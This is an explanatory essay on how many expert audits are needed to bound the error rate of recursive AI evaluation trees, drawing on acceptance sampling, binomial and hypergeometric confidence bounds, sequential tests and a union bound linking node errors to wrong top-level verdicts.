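# How many expert audits a recursive AI evaluation needs, and how to divide them among the levels of the tree

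## Evaluation trees, expert audits and the error rate to be bounded

Recursive evaluation is a method for judging work that is too long or too technical for one person to judge directly. AI systems judge small parts of the work, and further AI judgments combine those answers into a single verdict, such as whether a code base is safe to deploy or a literature review represents its sources fairly. People who rely on these verdicts need to know how often they are wrong. Experts can find out by checking the judgments, but one evaluation may contain hundreds, so in practice they check a random sample and infer the rest. The problem is how large the sample must be and how to divide it between the small judgments at the bottom and the combining judgments above. No published protocol seems to address exactly this problem. Statisticians in factory inspection and survey sampling worked out much of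 the mathematics long ago, and recent experiments with AI evaluators provide some of the numbers. The rest has to come from derivation and openly stated assumptions.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, describes how AI agents could help people evaluate other agents. In ordinary reward modeling, a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well with the model. This works only while the person can tell good behaviour from bad. For harder tasks, the paper proposes recursive reward modeling, in which a first agent, A₁, learns from direct human feedback, and each agent Aₖ₋₁ then helps the person evaluate the next agent, Aₖ. For example, if an agent writes a fantasy novel, helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters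 develop, so that the person can judge the book without reading all of it for every piece of feedback. Each helper has a narrower job than the novelist, so one might hope to train the helper first.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate. The mistakes of Aₖ₋₁ might lead to larger mistakes in Aₖ, or ensembles of agents and agents that look for errors might reduce them. If someone can bound the accumulation, and if reward modeling yields aligned agents in the first place, they suggest an argument by induction, in which the first agent is sound because a person judged it directly and each sound agent helps to make the next one sound. Without such a bound, every agent could be slightly worse than its helper, and the argument would then hold for a few steps and fail. The 2018 paper does not estimate how many. Audits measure the accumulation of errors inside a single evaluation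 rather than along a succession of agents. They check only existing judgments, so they cannot detect an aspect that nobody assessed. Leike and colleagues require the person to split the evaluation exhaustively because a new agent may optimise such an aspect in an arbitrary direction.

### The tree behind OpenAI's book summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models to summarise entire books, mostly novels, although the models could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book.

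Each of these tasks is a *node*. A *leaf* is a node with nothing below it, here a task that works on the book's own text. The *root* is the node that produces the final summary. A node's *height* is the length of the longest path from it down to a leaf, its *depth* is its distance from the root, and a *level* is the set of all nodes of the same height. On average a book had about 200 leaves and about 20 nodes at height 1, and the root was usually at height 3. For height 2, Wu and colleagues give only a target of up to eight summaries per node. Twenty summaries then need at least three nodes, so we assume three from here on. The tree then has 224 nodes, 89% of them leaves.

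| Height | Depth | Nodes | What one node takes in | Book passages beneath one node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (leaves) | 3 | 200 | one passage of the book | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | about 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 (assumed) | up to 8 summaries from height 1 | about 67 |
| 3 (root) | 0 | 1 | the summaries from height 2 | 200 |

The nodes of this tree write summaries, not judgments. Later sections use its shape and timings for an *evaluation tree*, in which each leaf gives a verdict on one passage and the root gives a verdict on the whole document. Such a tree also needs a *roll-up rule*, which turns lower verdicts into a higher one. The model in the book tree wrote a new summary from the old ones, but the rule in an evaluation tree may be as simple as averaging the scores or requiring every part to pass. The choice of rule determines how much one wrong leaf can distort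 the verdicts above it.

Wu and colleagues also timed their paid labelers. For a leaf, reading the passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two candidate summaries took another 1.5. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and writing its summary more than 1 hour, together over 50 times as long as a typical task inside the tree. If an expert also needs 4 minutes to check a leaf verdict (an assumption, since checking a verdict is not the same work as comparing two summaries), then checking all 200 leaves takes 800 minutes, or 13 hours and 20 minutes, about as long as reading the book and summarising it by hand. Splitting the work into nodes therefore saves the expert almost no time unless they check only some of the leaves.

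The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* makes a similar point about AI oversight in general. It mainly considers cases where people would understand any particular AI action if they investigated it for long enough, but each investigation would take too long to be practical. Audit sampling fits these cases because it assumes that an expert can settle any one node, and it is of little use where no expert could.

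### What the expert checks, and without what help

An *audit* is a check of one node by an expert who has no AI assistance. There are two kinds, which differ in how long they take and in what counts as an error. In a *local audit*, the expert takes the answers from below as given and checks only whether the node's verdict follows from them. In a *whole-subtree audit*, the expert checks whether the verdict is true of the original material beneath the node. Suppose that a leaf wrongly passes a faulty passage and the node above it, given ten passes, passes the chapter. Only a whole-subtree audit of the upper node would find an error. At a leaf the two audits are the same, because the leaf's input is the original text. Higher up, whole-subtree audits quickly become much longer. At the labelers' pace, the ten passages beneath a node at height 1 take 25 minutes to read, and the text beneath the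 root takes over 12 hours. Wu and colleagues chose the local standard and told labelers to judge a summary only against its direct input. They thought that letting labelers consult the book might have helped against accumulating errors, but it would have complicated the software and made the labelers' task harder, and their models could not take in enough text. One of their examples shows the kind of error a local audit can miss. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance, and the model, which had only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage. A labeler with the same few hundred words might well have accepted it. The *node error rate* is the share of nodes whose own step is wrong, which is what local audits measure.

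The expert gets no AI help because an audit is meant to find the nodes where the AI is wrong, and its help can make the expert less accurate on those nodes. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had paid raters check the facts in AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, raters who saw its judgment, evidence and reasoning did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. If an expert in an audit is misled in this way and agrees with a faulty verdict, the sample appears to contain fewer errors than it does, and the bound on the error rate comes out too low.

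Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same asymmetry in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their participants saw the two answers that a model thought most likely, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on items it had got wrong, though the researchers could not distinguish the smaller rise from chance. The assistance did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it did not clearly help on the items the model got wrong, which are the ones where an auditor would need it.

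Both groups recruited lay people online, and Xu and colleagues caution that experts might behave quite differently, so the evidence about experts is indirect. There is still some reason to expect trouble with experts too. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied evaluators who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always, and an expert auditing a good evaluation tree is in the same position. The simple oversight protocols it tested brought no overall advantage, although in one of its two studies people caught more of the model's mistakes when they saw arguments for both answers.

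A strict ban probably gives up little compared with a softer rule that lets experts see the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. When Jain and colleagues gave raters only that material, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. But the benefit disappeared in a later round with raters who had had more practice, and experts presumably resemble practised raters more than novices. Even a strict ban cannot hide all AI text from the expert, since a local audit starts from AI answers at the level below. The expert can, however, write down a verdict before looking at the node's own. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which committing to an answer first reduced over-reliance on AI advice.

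### Three quantities that an audit might bound

Suppose experts audit 60 nodes and find 2 errors. What they can conclude depends on which quantity they set out to bound, and there are at least three candidates.

They may care about one finished tree, for instance because a decision depends on its verdict. The 224 judgments already exist, and some fixed number of them are wrong. If the experts made no mistakes, auditing all 224 would give that number exactly, and auditing a sample would leave doubt only about the nodes outside it. W. Edwards Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, called such a study enumerative, meaning that it estimates how many units in a given list belong to some class. One of his examples was finding a fair price for an inventory.

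Or they may want the node error rate over many trees, because the same AI system will go on to evaluate documents that nobody has yet written. Deming called such a study analytic. It provides a basis for action on the process that produces the units, as in tests of wheat varieties or drugs. Auditing every node of one tree would still leave this rate uncertain, since the next document may be harder. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a closely related distinction between a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark and its accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the population is wider because it has to allow for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly over the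 population. Similarly, an auditor who samples 60 nodes from one tree and then quotes an error rate for the system in general ignores the uncertainty from the choice of tree. Even a random sample from many past trees supports conclusions about future ones only if the system and its documents stay much the same, which is a matter of judgment however large the sample is.

Users of the verdicts usually care most about the *top-level error rate*, the share of evaluation trees whose final verdict is wrong. Each tree counts as one observation, even if it has 224 nodes. Experts can measure this rate directly with whole-subtree audits of roots, which take about 13 hours each for book-length material, or try to infer it from quicker audits lower down, but the inference requires more than a node error rate. For example, two systems could each make exactly 2 mistakes in every 224-node tree, a node error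 rate of 0.9%. Every final verdict would be right in the first system if its roll-up rule averaged the mistakes away, and wrong in the second if one of the two mistakes always flipped the root. Audits of randomly chosen nodes could find the same number of mistakes in both systems. A bound on the node error rate therefore should not be treated as a bound on the top-level error rate, and how errors travel up the tree needs separate treatment.

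### What 95% confidence means

Audit results usually take a form like "the node error rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence". The 1% is a claim about the AI system, while the 95% describes the procedure that produced the claim. If many teams each drew a fresh random sample from the same nodes, audited it and computed a bound by the same rule, at least 95% of their bounds would, in the long run, be at or above the true error rate. About 5% could be too low, and a team may not be able to tell from its own data that its bound is one of them. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in this long-run sense in 1934. The guarantee holds only if the calculation's assumptions do, mainly that the sample was random, that the experts were right, and that the calculation allowed for any tendency of errors to cluster in the same tree.

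The 95% in this statement is the procedure's chance of success before the data are seen, not the probability that this system's error rate is below 1%. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists the second reading among the common misinterpretations, because a particular interval either contains the true value or does not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the mistake to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, including researchers and statisticians.

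The difference matters to anyone who uses audits to approve systems. Suppose that a regulator approves every system whose 95% upper bound falls below 1%, that developers submit 100 systems, and that all 100 have true error rates above 1%. The regulator will approve about five of them at most, and each of those will have a correctly computed 95% upper bound that is below its true error rate. If most of the submitted systems had been good, nearly all the approvals under the same rule would have been correct. To calculate the probability that an approved system meets the limit, the regulator also needs a *prior distribution*, which gives the probabilities of the various error rates before anyone audited a node.

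## How many audits bound a node error rate

The simplest audit result is a random sample of nodes in which the experts find no errors. This makes high node error rates implausible, and a larger sample makes lower rates implausible too. The rate may still be above zero, because the sample could easily have missed a few wrong nodes. The formulas below are standard, and the figures for evaluation trees are new calculations. The formulas and figures assume that the experts are always right and that finding one wrong node does not make finding another more likely. Later sections drop both assumptions.

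### When the experts find no errors

Suppose that a share p of all nodes is wrong. A randomly chosen node is right with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen nodes are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out the rate p with confidence 1 − α, the auditor needs a sample so large that an evaluator with that rate would produce a clean sample with probability α at most:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

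For a 5% error rate and 95% confidence, p and α are both 0.05. The formula gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean audits. An evaluator with an error rate above 5% would produce a clean sample less often, so the same 59 audits also rule out every higher rate. A plan that accepts the evaluator only if the sample contains no errors is called a *zero-failure plan*.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits, 95% confidence | Clean audits, 99% confidence | Expert hours at 95%, if an audit takes 4 minutes |
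| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 19.9 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 199.7 |

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the 95% column. ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Equivalently, n clean audits give an upper bound of about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 audits and 1% for 300.

A limit ten times as strict therefore takes about ten times as many audits, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. Simple sampling stops being practical by the last row. The book-sized tree described earlier has 224 nodes, so 2,995 audits are more than 13 such trees contain. At 4 minutes each, the time assumed earlier for a leaf, they would take an expert five 40-hour weeks.

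### When they find some

A zero-failure plan gives no bound once an error turns up, but the same reasoning still works. The auditor looks for the error rate at which a sample this good or better would be just barely plausible. If X is the number of errors in n audits, the chance of x errors or fewer is

P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to x,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i nodes out of n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this sum equal to α. With x = 0 the sum shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the zero-failure formula comes back.

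Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, introduced bounds of this kind and printed charts for planning sample sizes. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calls theirs by far the most widely used exact interval. Exact here means that the long-run share of correct bounds never falls below the stated confidence, whatever the true rate, and some regulators require this. The bounds are somewhat conservative because errors come in whole numbers, which usually puts the chance of a wrong bound a little below α.

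In the earlier example of 2 errors in 60 audits, the observed error rate is 3.3%, but the 95% upper bound is 10.1%, so the experts cannot quite rule out a rate of one in ten. To rule out a 5% error rate, they would have had to plan from the start for 93 audits if one error is allowed, or 124 if two are. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 audits with no errors allowed, 473 with one, and 628 with two.

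Many statistical programs report a two-sided interval by default, which splits the 5% chance of error between a lower and an upper limit. After 59 clean audits, the upper limit is 6.1%, and bringing it down to 5% takes 72. Someone who only needs to know that the error rate is not too high should use the one-sided bound and say so, or the same data will seem to support two different claims.

### When the nodes all belong to one finished tree

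The binomial formula assumes an unlimited supply of nodes, which suits claims about future documents. A single finished tree has a fixed number of nodes, so auditing a leaf reduces the number that could contain an undetected error. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* makes the same distinction in quality control between Type A sampling, which concerns a single lot of known size, and Type B sampling, which concerns the process that produced the lot.

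If 10 of the 200 leaves in the book-sized tree are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n leaves misses all 10 is C(190, n) / C(200, n). This follows from the *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes draws without replacement. The chance is 5.2% for n = 50 and 4.9% for n = 51, so 51 clean audits rule out 10 or more wrong leaves with 95% confidence. That is eight fewer than the binomial formula requires for a 5% rate.

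The saving disappears as the tree grows. To rule out a 5% error rate, the auditor needs 57 clean audits with 1,000 leaves and the full 59 with 10,000. Beyond a modest size, the number of leaves hardly affects the number of audits needed, although people often expect a sample to have to be a fixed percentage of the whole. Very strict limits on a small tree require auditing most of its leaves. To rule out 2 or more wrong leaves among 200, the experts must audit 155 and find no errors. To rule out a single wrong leaf, they must audit 190, so they might as well check all 200.

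*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) used the hypergeometric bound to check an AI filter for bug reports. The researchers collected 7,509 public records and had AI models screen them for one class of bug in the software that compiles and runs AI models, where the software loses track of which stored data belong to which value. The models excluded 6,729 records. To estimate how many of these exclusions were mistakes, the researchers drew 600 at random, and two people judged each one without seeing the models' decisions. They had decided beforehand to conclude that at least 95% of all the exclusions were correct if at most 21 of the 600 turned out to be relevant. They found 4, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 98.53% correct, or at most 99 mistaken exclusions among the 6,729. The binomial formula would have given 98.48%, so accounting for the finite number of exclusions made little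 difference, even with a sample of almost 9%.

Li and colleagues drew the sample in three batches of 200, which contained 0, 3 and 1 errors. If they had stopped after the first batch, they would have reported an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of mistaken exclusions. The second batch alone would have given about 3.8%. The filter had not changed between batches, and chance alone often produces a difference of this size when errors are rare.

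The audit shows that such a check can be done on a few hundred AI judgments, but it covered only one layer of screening and no roll-up. Outsiders cannot repeat it because the public release omits the sample lists and the individual decisions. The two reviewers initially disagreed on 8 of the 600 records and, after discussion, counted 4 errors, so the result depends a good deal on how they settled those disagreements.

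The share of relevant reports that the filter caught deserves more attention than the 98.53%. The researchers confirmed 264 relevant reports among the records the models kept, and they estimated from the audit that the models had discarded about 45 more. The filter therefore caught an estimated 85% of the relevant reports, with a 95% interval from 70% to 95%. It was nearly always right when it excluded a record, but it may still have lost one relevant report in seven because relevant reports were rare. Leaf verdicts can mislead in the same way. If 2% of passages are faulty, a leaf evaluator that passes every passage has a node error rate of only 2%, so it satisfies a 5% limit without finding any faults. An auditor who cares about missed faults should therefore bound the error rate among faulty passages separately.

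### How often a good evaluator fails

A zero-failure plan uses the fewest audits to keep bad evaluators from passing, but it also rejects many good evaluators. An evaluator with a true error rate of 1%, one-fifth of the limit, gets through 59 audits without an error with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%, so the plan rejects it about 45% of the time.

Factory inspectors have standard terms for this trade-off, which grew out of *acceptance sampling*, the practice of accepting or rejecting a whole batch of goods on the strength of a random sample. As NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* recounts, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method, and the US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to ship. A plan has two numbers, the sample size n and the *acceptance number* c, the most errors the sample may contain. NIST's *What kinds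 of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the other terms:

- The *acceptable quality level*, also called the acceptable quality limit, is an error rate good enough that the plan should usually accept it. The *producer's risk* is the chance that the plan rejects a batch at this level.
- The *lot tolerance percent defective*, or tolerance limit, is an error rate bad enough that the plan should rarely accept it. The *consumer's risk* is the chance that the plan accepts a batch at this level.
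- The *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance of acceptance against the true error rate.

For an evaluation tree, the producer is whoever built the evaluator and the consumer is whoever relies on its verdicts. The 95% confidence of the 59-audit plan sets the consumer's risk at 5% for a tolerance limit of 5%, but it does not set the producer's risk. The next table shows plans that allow more errors while keeping the consumer's risk at or just under 5%, with the chances computed from the binomial formula.

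| Errors allowed | Audits | Accepted if the true rate is 1% | Accepted if it is 2% | Accepted if it is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% | 4.9% |

Every plan in the table rejects an evaluator with a 5% error rate about 95% of the time, so the extra audits in the larger plans only reduce the chance of rejecting a good evaluator. Keeping that chance, the producer's risk, below 5% for an evaluator with a 1% error rate takes 181 audits, about three times the 59 needed when no failures are allowed. Under the 59-audit plan, an evaluator would need a true error rate of about 0.09%, almost sixty times lower than the 5% limit, to pass 95% of the time.

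Industrial practice usually accepts somewhat more consumer's risk. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the customary values as 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's. One of its plans takes 134 items from a batch of 1,000 and allows three defects. It accepts batches with 1% defective items 96.6% of the time and batches with 5% defective items 7.8% of the time. Li and colleagues also calculated in advance how often a good AI filter would fail their test. A filter that was correct on 97% of its exclusions, above the 95% they required, would still have failed about 19% of the time.

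The best plan depends on what happens after a rejection. One error in 59 audits raises the upper bound to 7.8%, which does not show that the evaluator is bad. If the plan provides for more audits after a rejection, the rejection adds only a few hours of work. If rejection means discarding the evaluator or delaying a release, a 45% chance of rejecting a good system is a large risk to take to save 122 audits.

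Inspectors can also check every item in a rejected batch and correct the defects they find, which requires no verdict on the evaluator. NIST gives a formula for the average share of items that remain defective, P × p × (N − n) / N, where P is the chance of acceptance and N is the size of the batch. For the 200-leaf tree with 51 audits and no errors allowed, this average never exceeds 0.53%, whatever the evaluator's true error rate. This is because a low error rate leaves few errors to miss, while at a high rate the sample nearly always contains an error and triggers the full check. The limit applies to the long-run average over many trees. The method also adds work, since the AI must redo the verdicts above any corrected leaf and, with a true error rate of 1%, experts would check an average of about 111 of the 200 leaves per tree.

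### Bounding a rate and estimating it

NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding whether a batch is acceptable, not for estimating its quality. Estimating quality can take many more audits. After 59 audits that find no errors, an auditor knows that the error rate is probably below 5%, but not whether it is 0.1% or 3%. Comparing two evaluators or tracking one over time requires that precision.

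A common way to plan an estimate uses *Hoeffding's inequality*. If p̂ is the share of errors in the sample and p the true rate, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for n gives n = ln(40) / (2ε²). Estimating the error rate to within 5 percentage points (ε = 0.05) requires 738 audits, more than twelve times the 59 that the zero-failure plan requires.

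The difference between bounding and estimating explains only part of that gap. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, including 50%, where samples vary the most, and it uses no information about the data except that each result lies between 0 and 1. The usual normal approximation gives 385 audits for the worst case and only 73 for an evaluator known to be wrong on about 5% of nodes, though the approximation is rough at such low rates. So 738 audits are always enough, and often far more than necessary. The inequality is more useful when experts grade errors on a scale, say from 0 for a sound verdict to 1 for a disastrous one, because the binomial formulas apply only when each verdict is marked right or wrong.

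The number of audits also grows at different rates for the two tasks. The zero-failure number rises in proportion to 1/p, so tightening the limit from 5% to 1% takes five times as many audits. Under Hoeffding's inequality, tightening the precision of an estimate from 5 points to 1 point takes 25 times as many, or 18,445. An auditor who only has to decide whether the evaluator is good enough should not spend audits on estimating the error rate.

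### Stopping before the planned number

Experts usually audit one node at a time, so they can check the results before deciding whether to continue, but extending a failed audit raises the consumer's risk. A plan of 59 audits with no errors allowed and a plan of 93 with one allowed each have a 5% consumer's risk when used alone. Suppose the experts start with the first plan and switch to the second if they find one error. An evaluator with a true error rate of exactly 5% passes the first plan 4.8% of the time. In another 2.6% of cases, it makes one error in the first 59 audits and none in the next 34, so its total chance of passing is 7.5%. If the experts are also willing to extend to 124, 153 and 181 audits, allowing two, three and four errors, the chance rises to about 12%. With no limit on extensions, the evaluator would eventually pass, because its running error rate keeps fluctuating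 and would at some point be low enough to meet a plan's limit.

The bound assumes that the sample size does not depend on the results. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a procedure that meets this condition and helps an organisation decide which AI answers to release without review. Collection of trial answers stops after exactly n expert evaluations, whether the answers were right or wrong. An exact binomial test then determines whether the error rate is below the organisation's tolerance. In a trial on financial questions with a 5% tolerance, the method eventually released 24% of answers without review, and about 1.2% of those were wrong.

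Cho and Sun also correct for comparing many release rules, since even if each test is sound, testing many rules makes it more likely that a bad one passes. For example, if a developer tried ten versions of an evaluator, each with a true error rate of 5%, and audited 59 fresh nodes for each, the chance that at least one version passes would be 39%. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of wrongly passing a version by ten, which requires 104 clean audits per version. Cho and Sun use a refinement of this correction that approves more of the good rules.

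Auditors can look early without breaking the guarantee if they choose the stopping rule in advance and calculate its risks. A *double sampling* plan allows one extra look. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the inspector takes 88 items from a batch of 1,000, accepts the batch if there is at most one defect and rejects it if there are four or more. With two or three defects, the inspector takes another 88 items and accepts if the two samples have at most four defects in total. The risks are about the same as for the single sample of 134. By the chapter's formula, the inspector checks an average of about 106 items when 1% of the items are defective and 113 when 5% are.

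The statistician Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* takes this to its limit by allowing a decision after every item. The auditor chooses a good error rate and a bad one, say 1% and 5%, and tracks how many times more likely the results so far are under the bad rate than under the good one. Each wrong node multiplies this ratio by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each right node multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. With both risks set at 5%, the auditor rejects the evaluator when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Two errors within the first eight audits therefore lead to rejection. Acceptance takes 72 audits if every node is right, and each error adds about 40 more.

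The first possible acceptance comes later than under the 59-audit plan, but this test is much less likely to reject good evaluators. By direct calculation, it takes an average of about 113 audits when the true error rate is 1% and 79 when it is 5%, while the fixed plan with similar risks always takes 181. The sequential test rejects an evaluator with a 1% error rate about 3% of the time and accepts one with a 5% error rate about 5% of the time. ISO (2006), the international standards body, states that sequential plans have the smallest average sample size of all plans with similar statistical properties. Their drawback is an unpredictable workload. The test takes longest for evaluators whose error rate is between 1% and 5%, and unless the plan sets a maximum, a single run can go well past 181 audits.

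Sequential plans suit leaf audits particularly well because an expert who needs 4 minutes for a leaf can easily decide after each one whether to continue. According to the textbook chapter, double and multiple sampling become difficult when each inspection takes days, as with some food safety tests. But sequential plans are no less sensitive than other plans to dependence between errors. The standard plans assume that faults occur randomly and independently, according to BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, and a run of related errors early in an audit could end it too soon.

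### A probability for the error rate itself

With a prior distribution, an auditor can also calculate the Bayesian probability that a particular evaluator's error rate is below 5%. If the auditor considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand, this probability is 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ after n clean audits. It passes 95% at 58 clean audits, one fewer than the zero-failure plan requires. The two statements are still different, and their near agreement depends on that particular prior.

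Suppose instead that 90% of the available evaluators are wrong on 6% of nodes and the other 10% are wrong on 1%. The chance of finding no errors in 59 audits is 2.6% for an evaluator of the worse type and 55% for one of the better type. An evaluator with no errors in its audits therefore still has about a 30% chance of exceeding the 5% limit. If the two types were equally common, that chance would be 4.5%, even though the audits and the 95% bound would be the same.

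The Bayesian result does not depend on why the experts stopped, which makes the approach attractive for audits that cannot follow a strict plan. Fifty-nine clean audits change the probabilities by the same factor whether the plan called for 59 or the experts stopped there because they liked the results. But the auditor has to defend the prior, and for a new evaluation system there may be little past evidence to base it on. A developer and a regulator could start from different priors and reach opposite decisions from the same 59 audits. The fixed-size and sequential plans avoid that dispute if everyone agrees on the plan before the first audit.

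## From node errors to a wrong top-level verdict

Fifty-nine clean audits can rule out a node error rate of 5%, but people act on the root verdict. Suppose each of the 224 nodes in the book-sized tree has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and any single error makes the root verdict wrong. The probability that the root verdict is right is then 0.99²²⁴, or about 11%. Under a roll-up rule that tolerates some node errors, the same 1% error rate could leave nearly every root verdict right.

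### What roll-up rules do with a wrong leaf

When each parent's score is a weighted average of its children's scores, an error in one child has less effect on the scores above it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to score AI agents that try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a rubric, a tree of requirements that the researchers wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves, from 69 in the smallest to 1,963 in the largest. An AI judge passes or fails each leaf, and the averages are computed up the tree until they give the root's score, which is the final score. Only the leaf verdicts can be wrong, because the rest is arithmetic. In a rubric of average size, with 416 equally weighted leaves, one wrong leaf changes the final score by 0.24 percentage points.

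That tolerance matters because the judge makes many mistakes. It agreed with human graders on 83% of leaves in a test on replications of five papers. At that rate, about 71 of 416 leaf verdicts would be wrong. If the errors were independent, chance variation in them would typically move the final score by only about 1.8 points.

However, averaging does not remove bias. Suppose the judge is wrong on 17% of the requirements an agent met and 17% of those it did not. An agent that truly met 20% of the requirements would then score about 30% on average, because the judge would have four times as many unmet requirements to wrongly pass as met ones to wrongly fail. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true score of 50%. This bias would affect a comparison between agents less than a claim about any one agent's score, since the agent with the higher true score would still score higher on average.

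Turning an average into a verdict also requires a cut-off. If a replication counts as successful at 50%, an error on a leaf worth 0.24 points can change the verdict only when the score is within 0.24 points of that cut-off.

Other rules let one leaf outweigh all the rest. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web research tasks, also breaks each task into a tree of pass-or-fail leaves, 34 on average and 357 at most. It marks some nodes as critical, and a failed critical node fails its parent. The score s(v) of a node v with children is

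- 0, if any critical child scores below 1;
- the average score of the non-critical children, if every critical child scores 1 and there are non-critical children;
- 1, if all the children are critical and every one scores 1.

One task is to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, while each piece earns partial credit. An answer loses its whole score if the AI judge wrongly decides that it exceeds the budget, but only a fifth of its score if the judge wrongly rejects one piece, such as the wardrobe.

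The benchmark also reports a success rate, the share of answers with a root score of exactly 1. Because scores are averaged, success requires every leaf to pass, critical or not. A human check of the judge found about 1% of its leaf verdicts wrong. If such errors were independent and equally common on every kind of leaf, a flawless answer would lose its perfect score 29% of the time in a tree with 34 leaves and 97% of the time in one with 357.

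Under this all-must-pass rule, wrong approvals are much rarer than wrong rejections. An answer with two real faults passes only if the judge misses both, which has about a 0.01% chance of happening if the misses are independent. An answer with one fault passes slightly less than 1% of the time. The effect of a wrong leaf therefore depends on the direction of the error and the true quality of the work, and an auditor who cares mainly about wrong approvals should calculate the two error rates separately.

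A majority vote among three AI judges is still correct when only one of them is wrong. If each judge is wrong independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, because at least two judges must be wrong on the same question. This improvement depends on the errors being independent. If the same confusing passages mislead all three judges, the majority is wrong as often as a single judge.

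### A bound on the top-level error rate

The following bound, newly derived from a standard inequality, covers all of these rules. It assumes that each step in the tree has one right answer given its inputs.

Suppose we go through a finished tree from the top down, visiting every node before the nodes beneath it. Wherever a node's own step is wrong, we replace its answer with the right one, carry the change up to the root, and note whether the final verdict changes. If the original verdict was wrong, then either at least one correction changed it, or it is still wrong even though every step is now right. The second case is a *decomposition error*, a wrong verdict that no node-level mistake accounts for.

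The *influence* of a level is the share of errors at that level whose correction changes the final verdict. A level with n nodes per tree, a node error rate p and influence I has an average of n × p × I verdict-changing errors per tree. The share of trees with at least one such error cannot exceed this average. Adding the levels together gives

top-level error rate ≤ Σ (n × p × I) + D,

where the sum runs over the levels and D is the share of trees with a decomposition error. The step from single errors to the whole tree is the *union bound*, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their chances. It holds even if errors cluster, so the inequality does not require independent nodes.

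The bound can use error rates from local audits because the corrections run from the top down. When the procedure reaches a node, the nodes beneath it are still uncorrected, so the node's step is wrong in exactly the cases where a local audit would find it wrong. If the corrections began with the leaves, the upper nodes would receive corrected inputs on which no expert had audited them, and their error rates might be different.

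The next table applies the bound to the book-sized tree. The error rates and influences are illustrative assumptions, except for the root's influence, because an error in the root's own step always changes the verdict.

| Height | Nodes | Node error rate | Influence | Contribution to the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (leaves) | 200 | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 1% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 1% | 30% | 0.9% |
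| 3 (root) | 1 | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |
| All levels | 224 | 1% | | 4.9%, plus D |

Here the single root contributes half as much as all 200 leaves combined. If every influence were 100%, the sum would be 224%, a valid but useless bound, since no error rate can exceed 100%. The exact answer for independent errors was 89%. The union bound overstates the error rate only slightly when the total is small, which is also when an auditor would want to use it.

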